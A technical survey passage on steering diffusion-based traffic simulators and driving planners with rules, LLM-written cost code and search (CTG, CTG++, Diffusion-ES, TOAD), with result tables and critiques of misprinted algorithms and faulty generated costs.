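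R = Σ ( a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ),

where step is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise. For three rules and a = 2.01, satisfying the top rule earns 8.12, more than the 6.05 that the two lower rules earn together. A trajectory that keeps only the top rule therefore beats one that keeps only the other two. The average robustness breaks ties between trajectories that satisfy the same rules. To obtain a gradient, the authors replace each step with a steep sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

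The steepness is a problem when a trajectory starts far from compliance. With the values that Veer and colleagues plot for two rules, a top rule at robustness −0.5 receives a gradient of about 0.00004 from its priority term and 0.5 from the average. The average treats both rules alike, so the priorities have almost no influence until the trajectory nearly satisfies a rule. Veer and colleagues also report many local maxima, so their planner first searches a tree of 7,776 candidate manoeuvres and uses gradients only to refine the best one. A guided sampler that starts from noise has no good candidate to refine, and a ranked reward would give it little direction in the early steps, when the overall shape of the trajectory is still undecided.

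## CTG: steering simulated traffic with temporal-logic rules

In 2022, developers who needed simulated traffic could use hand-written models or models learned from recordings. The learned models drove more like people, but developers could give instructions only to the hand-written ones. Zhong and colleagues knew of no traffic model that offered both realism and control, and in October of that year they presented CTG to provide them. The same group published a stronger successor, CTG++, a year later, but CTG's results are still worth examining in detail because the published tables include the rules on which guidance helped little or made results worse.

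### Why CTG generates controls

The controls that CTG's network generates are an acceleration a and a yaw rate, or turning rate, ω. The motion model that converts them into a path is a unicycle model. In its simplest form, with a time step of Δt, it updates the speed v, the heading θ and the position (x, y) as follows:

v ← v + a Δt

θ ← θ + ω Δt

x ← x + v cos θ Δt

y ← y + v sin θ Δt

A network that generated positions and speeds separately could produce a car whose positions imply 15 m/s while its generated speed is 10 m/s. The unicycle model prevents this because the position can only change along the heading and at the current speed. CTG recomputes the path from the controls after every sampling step, so the network never receives a path that contradicts the controls.

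Guidance also benefits, because the gradient reaches all the earlier controls, and the earliest have the most effect on position. Suppose a rule concerns the car's position at the end of a plan. Raising the acceleration by 1 m/s² for one 0.1-second step makes the car 0.1 m/s faster from then on. This moves its final position forward by 0.4 metres if four seconds remain, but by only 0.05 metres if half a second remains, so the gradient with respect to the earlier control is eight times as large.

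The unicycle model's equations do not limit acceleration or yaw rate, and they let a stationary vehicle turn on the spot, which a car cannot do. To keep the controls reasonable, CTG relies on the frozen network's learned behavior and caps each correction.

### The sampling procedure

CTG plans for all the vehicles in a scene at once, in the following steps:

1. The program reads each vehicle's current state, its local map and the recent traffic around it.
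2. It draws random controls for every vehicle and computes the paths that they produce.
3. At the highest of 100 noise levels, the network computes μ, the mean of the slightly less noisy controls.
4. The program computes the rule's robustness, J, on the path that μ produces, and takes one or more gradient steps on μ to raise it.
5. It caps the total change to each control.
6. It draws new controls from a normal distribution around the corrected mean, recomputes the paths and returns to step 3 at the next lower noise level.
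7. After the last noise level, it compares several samples made in this way and keeps the one with the best score.
8. The simulator executes the first few actions, and the program plans again.

CTG replans twice per simulated second, so each 20-second test scene requires 40 plans per vehicle and 4,000 network evaluations for each sample the program draws in parallel.

Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion*, reprint the algorithm and give the formula for μ, which is a weighted sum of the clean estimate and the current noisy controls. They use 100 noise levels on a cosine schedule, a standard way of spacing them. The standard formula for that schedule gives the following weights, with k counting down from 100 to 1 and βₖ standing for the variance of the noise that training adds at level k. (This β has nothing to do with the smoothing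 parameter of the soft minimum.)

| Level k | Weight of the clean estimate in μ | Weight of the current noisy controls | Largest correction allowed, βₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0006 |

For most of the procedure, CTG computes the rule's score on controls that are still largely noise. The unicycle model reduces the effect of this noise somewhat because it sums the accelerations, so random errors partly cancel. Even so, the score of a path computed from these controls only roughly predicts the score of the finished path.

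**The gradient step.** Write μ₀ for the network's mean and μⱼ for the mean after j inner steps. Each step is

μⱼ = μⱼ₋₁ + α ∇J(μⱼ₋₁),

where α is the step size. The sign is positive because J is a robustness and not a cost. CTG takes these steps with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step from a fresh start, that estimate is the size of the gradient itself. Every control with a non-zero gradient then moves by the same amount, α, and the rule determines only the direction.

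CTG's standard version takes one inner step per noise level. If the optimiser is reset each time, multiplying the rule's score by ten would change nothing, and α alone sets the guidance strength. This differs considerably from the exact guided distribution, in which each unit increase in cost makes a trajectory less likely by a fixed factor, but it means a designer doesn't have to worry about rules with tiny or huge gradients.

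**The cap.** After each inner step, the program limits the change in every control to the range from −βₖ to βₖ:

μⱼ ← μ₀ + clip(μⱼ − μ₀, −βₖ, βₖ).

The cap keeps the corrected mean close to what the frozen network proposed, so the network has a chance to restore realistic driving at the next level. It also means guidance has to make most of its corrections early in denoising. On the cosine schedule, the caps of the last ten levels add up to about 0.03 in the network's units, so a trajectory that still breaks the rule badly when those levels begin will probably go on breaking it.

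Unlike the line above, the printed algorithm takes the absolute value of μⱼ − μ₀ before clipping, which loses the direction of the correction. Suppose a speed limit requires a car to reduce its acceleration from 1.00 to 0.90, and the correction is capped at 0.03. The correct result is 0.97. With the absolute value, the change of −0.10 becomes +0.10, the cap reduces it to +0.03, and the car accelerates at 1.03. Guidance could then only raise the acceleration, so it could not have produced the large drop in speeding measured in the experiments. The absolute value is therefore almost certainly a misprint. The 2023 reprint repeats it, but calls the method projected gradient descent, which needs the signed difference. The "projection" here only limits the size of the correction and does not enforce the traffic rule. Implementations based on the printed algorithm should leave out the absolute value.

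CTG generates each vehicle's controls separately, but a rule such as "no collisions" depends on all the vehicles. CTG therefore samples all the vehicles in a scene as one batch, computes the score from all their paths and applies to each vehicle its own part of the gradient. If two paths cross, the gradient may push one car to brake and the other to speed up. This shared gradient is the only way one vehicle's plan affects another's, because the network's information about neighbours is limited to their past movement.

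As printed, the collision rule requires the centres of any two vehicles to stay more than a fixed distance apart, whatever the direction. This is crude, because no single distance suits both cars in the same lane and cars side by side. A car is about 4.5 metres long, so two cars in the same lane need at least that distance between their centres, but two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes can be safe with their centres only 3.5 metres apart.

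### The test

The researchers trained and tested CTG on nuScenes, a public dataset with 5.5 hours of recorded driving in two cities. They chose 100 scenes at random from the validation set, started each from the recorded situation and let the model drive all the vehicles for 20 seconds. They did not simulate pedestrians or cyclists.

They derived the parameters of the rules from the recordings, to avoid asking for something impossible such as a waypoint off the road.

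| Rule | Request | Measure of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Stay below the 75th percentile of the speeds of the scene's moving vehicles | Average excess over the limit |
| Target speed | Drive at half the recorded speed at each time step | Average deviation from the target |
| No collision | Keep clear of all other vehicles | Share of vehicles that collide |
| No off-road | Stay on the drivable area | Share of vehicles that leave it |
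| Waypoint | Reach the position that the recorded car reached after 15 seconds | Smallest distance to the waypoint |
| Stop sign | Stop inside a box of 20 by 20 metres, centred on the recorded position after 5 seconds | Lowest speed inside the box |

The wording of the measures follows the 2023 paper. CTG's own rule table gives most of them as sums over vehicles and time steps, but the reported values only make sense as averages.

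The researchers also measured realism deviation and failure rate for every rule. Realism deviation measures how much simulated driving differs from recorded driving. The researchers made histograms of the size of the acceleration along the direction of travel, the size of the sideways acceleration, and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and recorded histograms for each quantity and averaged the three distances. The Wasserstein distance is the least total shifting needed to turn one histogram into the other, so lower values mean a closer match. Failure rate is the average share of vehicles in a scene that collide or leave the road.

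Realism deviation does not take lanes, gaps or right of way into account, so a car that drives smoothly down the wrong side of the road can score well. It also penalises some requests however well the model carries them out. A car that takes a bend at half the recorded speed has a quarter of the sideways acceleration, so traffic that obeyed the target-speed rule perfectly would still differ from the recording.

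### What guidance changed

Without guidance or sample selection, CTG's model had a realism deviation of 0.396 and a failure rate of 0.301, meaning that about 30% of vehicles crashed or left the road within 20 seconds. The guided results below also include selection of the best sample.

| Rule | Violation without guidance | Violation with guidance | Realism deviation with guidance | Failure rate with guidance |
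|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1.380 m/s | 0.019 m/s | 0.359 | 0.165 |
| Target speed | 2.662 m/s | 0.150 m/s | 0.855 | 0.179 |
| No collision | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.569 | 0.271 |
| No off-road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.455 |
| Waypoint | 7.05 m | 1.94 m | 0.564 | 0.387 |
| Stop sign, combined with no off-road | 2.573 m/s and 0.369 | 0.528 m/s and 0.338 | 0.288 | 0.326 |
| Waypoint after 10 seconds, combined with recorded speed | 3.87 m and 2.202 m/s | 1.21 m and 0.231 m/s | 0.738 | 0.329 |

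Guidance worked best on speed, removing about 99% of the speed-limit violation and 94% of the deviation from the target speed. For collisions, waypoints and stop signs, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the violation remained. One would expect this order from the unicycle model, because speed follows directly from the accelerations, while position also depends on the heading and earlier motion. A collision depends on a second vehicle too. A waypoint 15 seconds ahead can also lie beyond the end of a plan that covers only the next few seconds, and guidance can then only pull the car closer with each new plan.

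The stop-sign figure means that cars were still moving at 0.528 m/s on average at their slowest point in the box. The printed logical formula is false even for a driver who stops correctly and then drives on, but the measure does not depend on the formula, so this flaw does not affect it. The formula's gradient evidently still slowed the cars inside the box. In one scene on Zhong and colleagues' project page, the average lowest speed was 0.001 m/s.

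All these figures are averages, and none gives the share of vehicles that obeyed the rule. An average excess of 0.019 m/s could come from many cars slightly over the limit or from one in a hundred exceeding it by nearly 2 m/s. A developer who needs every simulated car to stay within the limit can't tell from the table how often cars would exceed it.

### The off-road rule

CTG's guidance barely improved compliance with the off-road rule. The share of vehicles off the road fell from 0.369 to 0.341, while the failure rate rose from 0.301 to 0.455, the highest of any method tested under that rule.

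The rule's gradient probably explains part of the increase. The formula requires a minimum distance from off-road points, so the gradient pushes a car away from the nearest edge and towards the middle of the road, where other vehicles are. In one scene from Zhong and colleagues' 2023 paper, CTG kept every car on the road, but one of them ran into several stationary vehicles. That scene alone can't account for the whole increase.

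A car can also comply with the off-road rule while on the wrong part of the road, because the rule doesn't cover the direction of travel. On the project page, Zhong and colleagues describe a scene in which a competing method had no off-road violations even though one of its cars had entered a lane with oncoming traffic.

Some of the difficulty may come from the measurement. A vehicle that leaves the road should count as a failure, so the failure rate should be at least as high as the off-road rate. Without guidance, however, the off-road rate was 0.369 and the failure rate only 0.301, so the two measures must define leaving the road differently. The off-road measure in CTG's rule table counts any vehicle whose centre comes within a set distance of an off-road point, which may include cars parked close to the kerb that guidance could do little about.

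### Comparison with optimisation after sampling

No earlier traffic model followed rules of this kind, so the researchers adapted three existing ones. SimNet learns to imitate the recorded driver and returns one fixed prediction. TrafficSim, a different type of generative model, draws varied samples from a compact internal code. BITS chooses a short-term goal and then drives towards it. Each had a version that optimised its output at test time using CTG's guidance cost function. The optimiser changed the finished controls for SimNet and BITS, and the internal code for TrafficSim.

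CTG had the lowest violation under three of the five single rules (speed limit, target speed and no off-road), while BITS with optimisation did better under the other two. Guidance contributed little to CTG's lead on the off-road rule, since its model already had a lower violation before guidance (0.369) than any competitor had after optimisation (at least 0.405 across the tests).

| Rule | Method | Violation | Realism deviation | Failure rate |
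|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | BITS with optimisation | 0.028 | 1.617 | 0.354 |
| No collision | CTG | 0.040 | 0.569 | 0.271 |
| Waypoint | BITS with optimisation | 1.53 m | 1.280 | 0.442 |
| Waypoint | CTG | 1.94 m | 0.564 | 0.387 |
| No off-road | BITS with optimisation | 0.435 | 1.261 | 0.343 |
| No off-road | CTG | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.455 |

BITS's better scores came with less realism. Its deviation was more than twice CTG's under both rules. It had the fewest collisions by the rule's measure, yet its failure rate, which counts vehicles that crashed or left the road, was higher than CTG's, perhaps because cars that swerve to avoid each other can easily end up off the road. SimNet with optimisation shows a similar pattern in one waypoint scene on the project page. It missed by 2.2 metres on average, compared with 3.2 for CTG, but Zhong and colleagues point out that SimNet's paths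 were curvy and led to several collisions.

There is good reason to expect guidance to preserve realism better than optimising a finished trajectory. During sampling, the frozen network processes the trajectory again after each guidance step and can correct an unnatural swerve, whereas an optimiser applied afterwards has nothing to pull the trajectory back towards human driving. The comparison with the three competitors is weak evidence for this, because their models were already less realistic before any steering, which accounts for most of the gap. SimNet without optimisation had a deviation of about 0.9, BITS about 1.1 and TrafficSim about 1.4, against 0.396 for CTG.

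A fairer comparison uses CTG's own model for both methods. Under the speed-limit rule, all three measures got worse when the researchers replaced guidance with optimisation of the finished controls, but the differences were much smaller than those between CTG and the competitors. Every version with this optimisation step had a realism deviation between 0.43 and 0.46, compared with 0.359 for standard CTG. Guidance seems to be the better method, but CTG's advantage over BITS and SimNet came mainly from its generator.

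### What each part contributed

The researchers also removed or changed the parts of CTG one at a time, again under the speed-limit rule.

| Version | Speed-limit violation (m/s) | Realism deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CTG | 0.019 | 0.359 | 0.165 |
| No guidance, no sample selection | 1.380 | 0.396 | 0.301 |
| Sample selection only | 1.327 | 0.387 | 0.294 |
| Guidance only | 0.039 | 0.434 | 0.223 |
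| Three inner steps | 0.016 | 0.459 | 0.202 |
| Five inner steps | 0.016 | 0.456 | 0.197 |
| Guidance plus optimisation of the finished controls | 0.013 | 0.443 | 0.185 |
| Network trained on controls only | 0.018 | 0.206 | 0.282 |
| No unicycle model | 0.053 | 3.420 | 0.612 |
| No unicycle model, guidance or selection | 1.280 | 3.325 | 0.752 |

Choosing the best of several unguided samples reduced the violation by only 4%, and Zoellner and colleagues later had a similarly weak result with their robot arm. Guidance alone reduced the violation by 97%. Once the samples were guided, some complied much better than others, so choosing the best one halved the remaining violation. It also improved realism and the failure rate, although the program selected only for the speed limit. The researchers do not explain this. Perhaps guidance had also conflicted with the network in the samples that broke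 the limit most.

Extra inner steps lowered the violation only from 0.019 to 0.016, but they raised realism deviation by more than a quarter. The gain was probably small because of the cap. Once a control has moved by βₖ, further steps in the same direction do not change it, although they can push other controls to the cap. Optimising the finished controls after guidance gave the lowest violation, 0.013, and raised realism deviation by a similar amount.

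The unicycle model mattered most for realism. Without it, the deviation rose almost tenfold and well over half the vehicles failed. Guidance still kept the average excess over the limit to 0.053 m/s, so this version would look successful if judged only on how well it followed the rule.

In standard CTG, the training loss compares both the controls and the resulting path with the recording. When the researchers trained the network on controls alone, accelerations matched the recorded ones more closely and realism deviation fell to 0.206, the best value in the table, but the failure rate rose to 0.282. Small errors in the controls add up to large errors in position, which the realism measure misses because it is based on accelerations and jerk.

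These results all concern the speed limit, the rule on which guidance did best, so they can't show whether sample selection or extra inner steps would have helped with collisions or the road edge.

### The price in realism

Zhong and colleagues present CTG as improving the trade-off between control and realism, but in their results the trade-off depends heavily on the rule. By their measure, guidance made the traffic less realistic in five of the seven settings, and the deviation from realistic traffic more than doubled for target speed. Guidance made the traffic slightly more realistic for the speed limit and the stop sign, so obeying a rule does not always reduce realism. The failure rate fell under the three single rules on speed and collisions, and rose in every setting that involved a waypoint or the road edge. Slower cars have more time to avoid trouble, and a car heading for a fixed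 point may have to cut across others.

The 2023 paper tested CTG again, using 10-second scenes and only moving vehicles. CTG still beat BITS with optimisation on the speed limit (0.029 against 0.120 m/s) and target speed (0.281 against 0.742 m/s), but again did worse on collisions (0.052 against 0.041). Under the off-road rule, 0.2% of vehicles left the road, compared with 34% in the first test, so the two papers' results are not comparable. CTG's failure rate under that rule was again higher than BITS with optimisation's (0.172 against 0.105).

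CTG's advantage in realism, however, was no longer consistent. BITS with optimisation had the lower deviation under both speed rules, 0.058 against 0.075 for the speed limit and 0.072 against 0.105 for target speed. CTG kept its lead under the collision and road-edge rules. Zhong and colleagues attribute CTG's unrealistic interactions to the fact that it treats each vehicle separately. If guidance slows a leading car, nothing in the model makes the car behind it slow down as well, and the two may collide.

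## CTG++ and Diffusion-ES: costs written from plain-language instructions

To use CTG, someone must write each request as a temporal-logic formula or as differentiable code, which a test engineer may be unable to do even when they know exactly what the traffic should do. In CTG++ (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a large language model writes the cost from an English sentence, and that cost guides a new traffic model. *Diffusion-ES* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model to write the code, but replaces the gradient with a search, so the code no longer has to be differentiable. Newer systems have achieved better results than both, but later work still builds on the two methods.

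### One network for the whole scene

Unlike CTG, CTG++ uses one network to generate the controls of all the vehicles together. The network is a transformer with separate attention layers that pass information between the time steps of one vehicle, between vehicles, and between a vehicle and nearby lanes. The sampling procedure is the same as CTG's.

The network describes each vehicle's movement in coordinates centred on that vehicle, so shifting or rotating the whole scene changes nothing. Because these coordinates leave out where the other vehicles are, the network also receives relative positions, headings and speeds. In training, the recordings supply these values for future time steps. During sampling, CTG++ estimates them by assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. If guidance makes a leading car brake, the network receives that car's planned controls, but the relative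 positions don't reflect the braking.

Both design choices reduced the failure rate. For a rule about keeping a distance, the rate was 0.173 with both, 0.227 without the relative information, and 0.886 when the network used one set of coordinates for the whole scene.

### From a sentence to a trajectory

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 without any further training. Their prompt contains:

- a description of the input, which gives each vehicle's position, speed, heading, acceleration and yaw rate every 0.1 seconds
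- six helper functions, which convert coordinates, select a vehicle, or project a trajectory onto the current, left or right lane
- two examples of a request with its code, one for an acceleration limit and one for keeping a vehicle to the left of another
- the user's request.

One request was that vehicle 1 should always stay within 10 to 30 metres of vehicle 2. GPT-4 returned code that converts both paths to shared coordinates, measures the distance dₖ between the vehicles' centres at each time step k, and computes

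C = average over k of [ max(0, 10 − dₖ) + max(0, dₖ − 30) ].

Suppose vehicle 1 is falling behind and the distances at four time steps are 26, 29, 32 and 34 metres. The last two exceed the 30-metre limit by 2 and 4 metres, so the cost is (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. Only those two steps produce a gradient. Since the distance depends on both positions, guidance makes vehicle 1 speed up and vehicle 2 slow down. The user may have wanted only vehicle 1 to adapt, but the code doesn't restrict the change to vehicle 1.

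CTG++ uses the gradient in sampling as CTG does, except that an implementation has to subtract it to lower a cost. The printed algorithm still adds it. In the published example, vehicle 1 follows vehicle 2 straight ahead and then slightly to the right, at the requested distance and without crashing.

### How well CTG++ followed the generated costs

The researchers tested two generated costs, one for the distance rule and one for making one vehicle collide with another. They ran 10-second simulations of nuScenes scenes and chose pairs of moving vehicles that were 10 to 30 metres apart in the recording at the start and again two seconds later. Of 100 scenes, 40 had a suitable pair for the distance rule and 50 had one for the collision.

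| Request | Method | Violation | Failure rate | Realism deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10–30 m away | BITS, choosing among samples | 2.615 m | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Keep 10–30 m away | BITS with optimisation | 0 | 0.240 | 0.097 |
| Keep 10–30 m away | CTG | 0 | 0.343 | 0.077 |
| Keep 10–30 m away | CTG++ | 0 | 0.173 | 0.077 |
| Collide | BITS, choosing among samples | 0.660 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
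| Collide | BITS with optimisation | 0.130 | 0.277 | 0.068 |
| Collide | CTG | 0 | 0.356 | 0.074 |
| Collide | CTG++ | 0 | 0.264 | 0.085 |

For the collision request, the violation is the share of scenes in which the two vehicles did not collide.

The distance rule was an easy test, because every pair started within the permitted range and three of the four methods had no measurable violation. CTG++'s advantage was its failure rate, which was half of CTG's. Under the collision request, BITS's lower failure rate doesn't count in its favor, because it produced the requested crash in only a third of the scenes.

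CTG++ also violated the hand-written rule against collisions less than CTG did (0.036 compared with 0.052). Violations of the speed-limit rule were almost equal (0.028 and 0.029 m/s). These results fit the expectation that generating vehicles jointly helps most when a rule depends on how they interact.

All the methods received the same costs, so the table compares traffic models and doesn't show how often GPT-4 writes a correct cost. Zhong and colleagues print five requests they count as successes and two failures, but give no success rate. One failed request was for two vehicles to move to the rightmost lane one after the other and then turn right at the next intersection. The code only penalised distance from the lane to the right, and left out the order and the turn. The prompt included no function for finding an intersection, and the researchers expect more map functions and examples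 to help. In the other failure, GPT-4 got the meaning of "cut in" wrong and rewarded a car for pulling ahead without moving sideways.

### Diffusion-ES: search in place of a gradient

Even a correct cost is useless for guidance if it has no gradient. A cost of 1 for running a red light and 0 otherwise is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives the sampler no direction. Diffusion-ES only needs a reward, a number that is higher for a better trajectory, and computes it on finished plans:

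1. The frozen model generates 128 plans, each covering the next eight seconds.
2. The program computes the reward R of every plan.
3. It draws a new set of plans from the old one, with repeats allowed. The chance of drawing a plan is proportional to exp(τR), where τ controls how strongly the draw favours high rewards.
4. It adds a little noise to every plan it has drawn.
5. The frozen model removes the noise, which gives a slightly different plan, and the program returns to step 2.
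6. After 20 rounds, it returns the plan with the highest reward.

Step 4 adds five of the model's 100 levels of noise at first and one by the end, so the changes get smaller as the search proceeds. The frozen model then removes the noise, which would otherwise leave the plans jagged, so the new plans still resemble recorded driving.

Suppose three plans have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and τ is 1. The chances of drawing them are 9%, 24% and 67%. If the plans did not change, a second round would shift the expected shares to 2%, 12% and 87%. The first round weights plans as the ideal guided distribution does, with τ as the guidance strength. Each further round applies the weight again, so the search moves towards the plan with the highest reward. This suits an on-board planner, which needs one good plan, but it would remove much of the variety that a traffic simulator needs.

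The frozen model in Diffusion-ES has learned how vehicles move but receives no information about the scene, so the reward has to account for the road and the traffic. To compute the reward, the program simulates a vehicle following the plan, assumes that all other vehicles keep their current velocity, and scores the outcome with nuPlan's driving metrics and extra terms for speed and following distance. This calculation includes yes-or-no checks, which the search can use.

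Diffusion-ES scored 92 out of 100 on nuPlan, a closed-loop driving benchmark, matching PDM-Closed, a hand-designed planner with the best previous result. A diffusion model that received the scene as input but did no search scored 50. Diffusion-ES and PDM-Closed both optimise a reward modelled on the benchmark's metrics, which probably accounts for part of their lead over methods that only imitate recorded driving.

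Yang and colleagues also compared Diffusion-ES's search to gradient guidance on following a lane at a target speed, a task with a differentiable reward. Diffusion-ES had a lane error of 0.61, compared with 1.22 for guidance, and a speed error of 0.79, compared with 0.96. They suggest that the gradient was misleading on plans that were still noisy. The test used only 14 scenes, and they do not report giving both methods the same computing time.

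### Instructions with several stages

In the language experiments, the model gets 24 examples of instructions paired with programs. It then writes a program that modifies the standard driving reward, so it doesn't have to write collision avoidance from scratch.

The programs can pause and resume. For "change lanes to the right, then change lanes to the left", the program rewards progress to the right lane until the car arrives, and then rewards the move back. Expressing this sequence in signal temporal logic requires nested operators, and a fixed cost would have to reward both moves at once.

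The researchers tested eight manoeuvres, including unprotected turns, overtaking and weaving through several lanes of dense traffic, with ten random variations of the surrounding traffic. PDM-Closed is limited to paths in its current lane, so they also tested a version that could change lanes. Diffusion-ES beat this version on four of the eight tasks. It did much worse when its frozen model received the scene as input, because that model generated fewer unusual manoeuvres for the search.

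A person wrote each instruction for a particular scene and referred to cars by number. Some instructions also contained a prediction, such as "Car 20 will slow down". Here the example program halves the car's predicted speed. The reward may then favour pulling in front of the car, which is safe only if it does slow down. A planner that accepts such instructions needs to check the prediction separately, because checking the plan under the same assumption would not reveal a wrong prediction.

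### TOAD: searching with a learned scorer

Many camera-based planners propose several plans and choose one using a scorer, a network trained to predict driving quality. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, which uses a frozen scorer as the reward for a search. TOAD does not involve language, but it shows what happens when a search optimises an imperfect score.

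TOAD uses the cross-entropy method, an older search technique. It converts the planner's chosen plan into accelerations and yaw rates and draws 64 random variations around it. It keeps the eight best, fits a normal distribution to them and draws the next 64 from that distribution. Five rounds are enough for most planners, but those that choose from thousands of stored plans get 100. The objective also penalises discomfort and distance from the original plan. TOAD returns either the mean of the final distribution or the original plan, whichever scores better.

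TOAD uses a motion model to keep the variations physically plausible and a distance penalty to keep them close to the original. Unlike Diffusion-ES, it does not send them back through a generative model.

On NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded scenes, TOAD raised the score of the planner DrivoR from 54.6 to 56.3 out of 100 and that of a weaker planner, iPad, from 34.7 to 49.8. Much of iPad's improvement came from using DrivoR's better scorer, since re-ranking iPad's original plans with that scorer raised its score to 45.6. Re-ranking lowered the score of a third planner, Hydra-MDP, from 40.9 to 37.3, while search raised it to 49.7. In closed-loop simulation, TOAD improved DrivoR's score on three of four datasets and lowered it slightly on the fourth.

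The choice of scorer mattered more than the search. DrivoR's scorer was trained to judge freely generated plans. When the same search used a scorer trained only on a fixed set of plans, DrivoR's result fell from 54.6 to 24.7. Xu and colleagues then made the search stop when the scorer's confidence dropped, and accepted a new plan only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. These safeguards brought the result back to 54.2, which was no gain over the original 54.6.

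Even good scorers have errors. With DrivoR's scorer, iPad's performance peaked after five rounds and then declined. Across three planners, TOAD gave a worse result than the original plan in 21–35% of NAVSIM-v2 scenes, and in 5–17% the loss was severe. TOAD's final comparison can't prevent this, because it uses the same scorer as the search.

### Gradient and search compared

**Model calls.** Gradient guidance in CTG++ requires 100 network evaluations for each sampled plan, with one cost gradient at each. The full version of Diffusion-ES uses 100 evaluations to create each of its 128 starting plans and about 60 more over the 20 search rounds, and it computes nearly 2,700 rewards. Planning took 5.85 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for sampling without a search. A version with 32 plans, ten noise levels and two rounds took 0.5 seconds and still scored 91 on nuPlan. (Because the frozen model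 ignores the scene, the program could also reuse the starting plans.)

TOAD needs much less computation because it processes the camera images once and repeats only a small scoring step. Five rounds add 1.9 milliseconds if the scorer is part of the planner. A separate scorer has to process the images again, which adds about 100 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent with the same scorer and controls. It improved DrivoR's score by 0.5 points and added 99.7 milliseconds, while the cross-entropy method improved the score by 1.7 points. Gradient ascent was applied to a finished plan, so the comparison doesn't show how guidance during sampling would have performed.

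A search needs some initial plans that are close to what the user wants. If 1% of the frozen model's plans do what the user wants, a set of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 12%, and the search depends on small changes that each improve the reward. Guidance can produce behaviour that the frozen model rarely generates, as in the robot-arm experiment, where choosing among samples had little effect. However, guidance needs a gradient that points the right way, and it may not have one in the stopped-truck example. A search can choose either side of the truck because it scores finished plans.

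Some good plans are hard to find with either random search or gradients. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which good stopping positions span only 0.3 metres. Moving the requested endpoint sideways by 5 centimetres changed the benchmark score from 100 to 0. A random search can miss such a narrow region, and a gradient gives no information about a sudden jump until the plan reaches it.

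A gradient follows the slope of the score even where that slope comes from an error. A search needs no slope, but each additional plan it considers is another chance to pick one that the score overrates. Rao and colleagues found that, across six planners, enlarging the set of plans improved the best plan available but worsened the plan that a single scorer chose. In its later stages, their method therefore replaces a plan only if two frozen scorers both predict an improvement. The method reduced the share of scenes with a score of zero from 1.63% to 1.13%. It raised about half of the scenes that had scored zero above zero, so it must also have lowered some others to zero.

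### Code that runs but encodes the wrong rule

A developer can read a generated cost function but not a learned scorer. Reading the code doesn't reliably catch errors, though, since the papers themselves present faulty code as correct.

Zhong and colleagues count the code for "vehicle 1 should collide with vehicle 2" as a success. A suitable cost is max(0, d − r), where d is the distance between the vehicles' centres and r is a collision radius, because it falls as the vehicles approach each other. The printed code instead computes max(0, r − d), with r set to 1 metre, although a comment in the code describes the correct rule. This cost is zero when the centres are more than a metre apart and highest when they coincide, so lowering it pushes colliding vehicles apart. Reversing the sign would not fix it, because the gradient would still be zero until the centres were within a metre, and by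 then the vehicles would already have collided. CTG++ produced a collision in every test scene, so the experiments almost certainly used different code.

The paper also calls GPT-3.5's code correct, but that code contains the same mistake. A developer who compared the two models' answers would have found that they agreed.

In another example listed as a success, vehicle 1 is supposed to hit vehicle 2 from behind. The code multiplies a yes-or-no collision test by the distance that vehicle 1 is ahead of vehicle 2. The result is zero, the lowest possible cost, whenever the vehicles don't collide, so replacing the gradient with a search would not help. The failed "cut in" code has a further error that the paper does not mention: it should apply to a car on the left, but by the convention in the prompt's example it selects a car on the right.

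The Diffusion-ES prompt also contains a reversed condition. The instruction is to change lanes once car 2 is slower than the speed limit, but the program waits while car 2 is below the limit and changes lanes when it no longer is. This pair is one of the 24 examples that the language model is supposed to imitate, so the mistake could carry over into new programs.

Code with any of these errors might still run. *LD-Scene* (2025), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios, has a language model fill in a template that includes tested forms of collision cost, and adds a debugger that revises faulty code. With a template, a developer can check the sign of a cost once and then reuse that cost. A debugger that responds only to error messages would not correct a reversed sign.

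A better check is to run the cost on a few short trajectories whose correct ranking is obvious. For the collision request, two cars that collide should have a lower cost than two cars that stay 30 metres apart, and the printed code fails this test. If the cost is meant for gradient guidance, the developer should also check that the gradient is not zero at 30 metres and that a small step against it brings the cars closer. The request to collide from behind needs three cases: a rear-end collision, a different collision and no collision. For a program with several stages, the test should include the events that trigger each stage.

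The developer can also write separate code to measure violations in the finished simulation, as Zhong and colleagues did. This tests the whole system, but writing a new measure for every request requires much of the expertise the language model was supposed to replace. It is easier to draw simple test cases, such as two cars that collide and two that don't.

*LearningFlow* (2025) uses language models to write and revise rewards for training a driving policy, which changes the policy's weights. Its prompt requires the code to return each part of the reward separately as well as the total. This would also be useful for guidance costs, because a part that is missing or always zero is easier to spot in a list than in a sum.

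*DriveReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model with about a billion parameters instead of generated code. The model takes the front camera image and the instruction, then outputs a written assessment of the trajectory and a score as text. This avoids programming errors but brings back TOAD's problem with learned scorers. A developer would have to test the model on trajectories unlike its training data before letting a search optimise its score.

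## Diffusion Planner and G2DP: guiding the controlled vehicle in closed loop

A planner on board a vehicle must deliver its plan on time, and the vehicle then starts to follow it, whereas a traffic simulator can wait for a slow sample and discard a bad one. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, built Diffusion Planner for use on board, with a set of guidance costs. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *G2DP*, kept much of the design but took their guidance gradients from a predicted map of where other road users will be.

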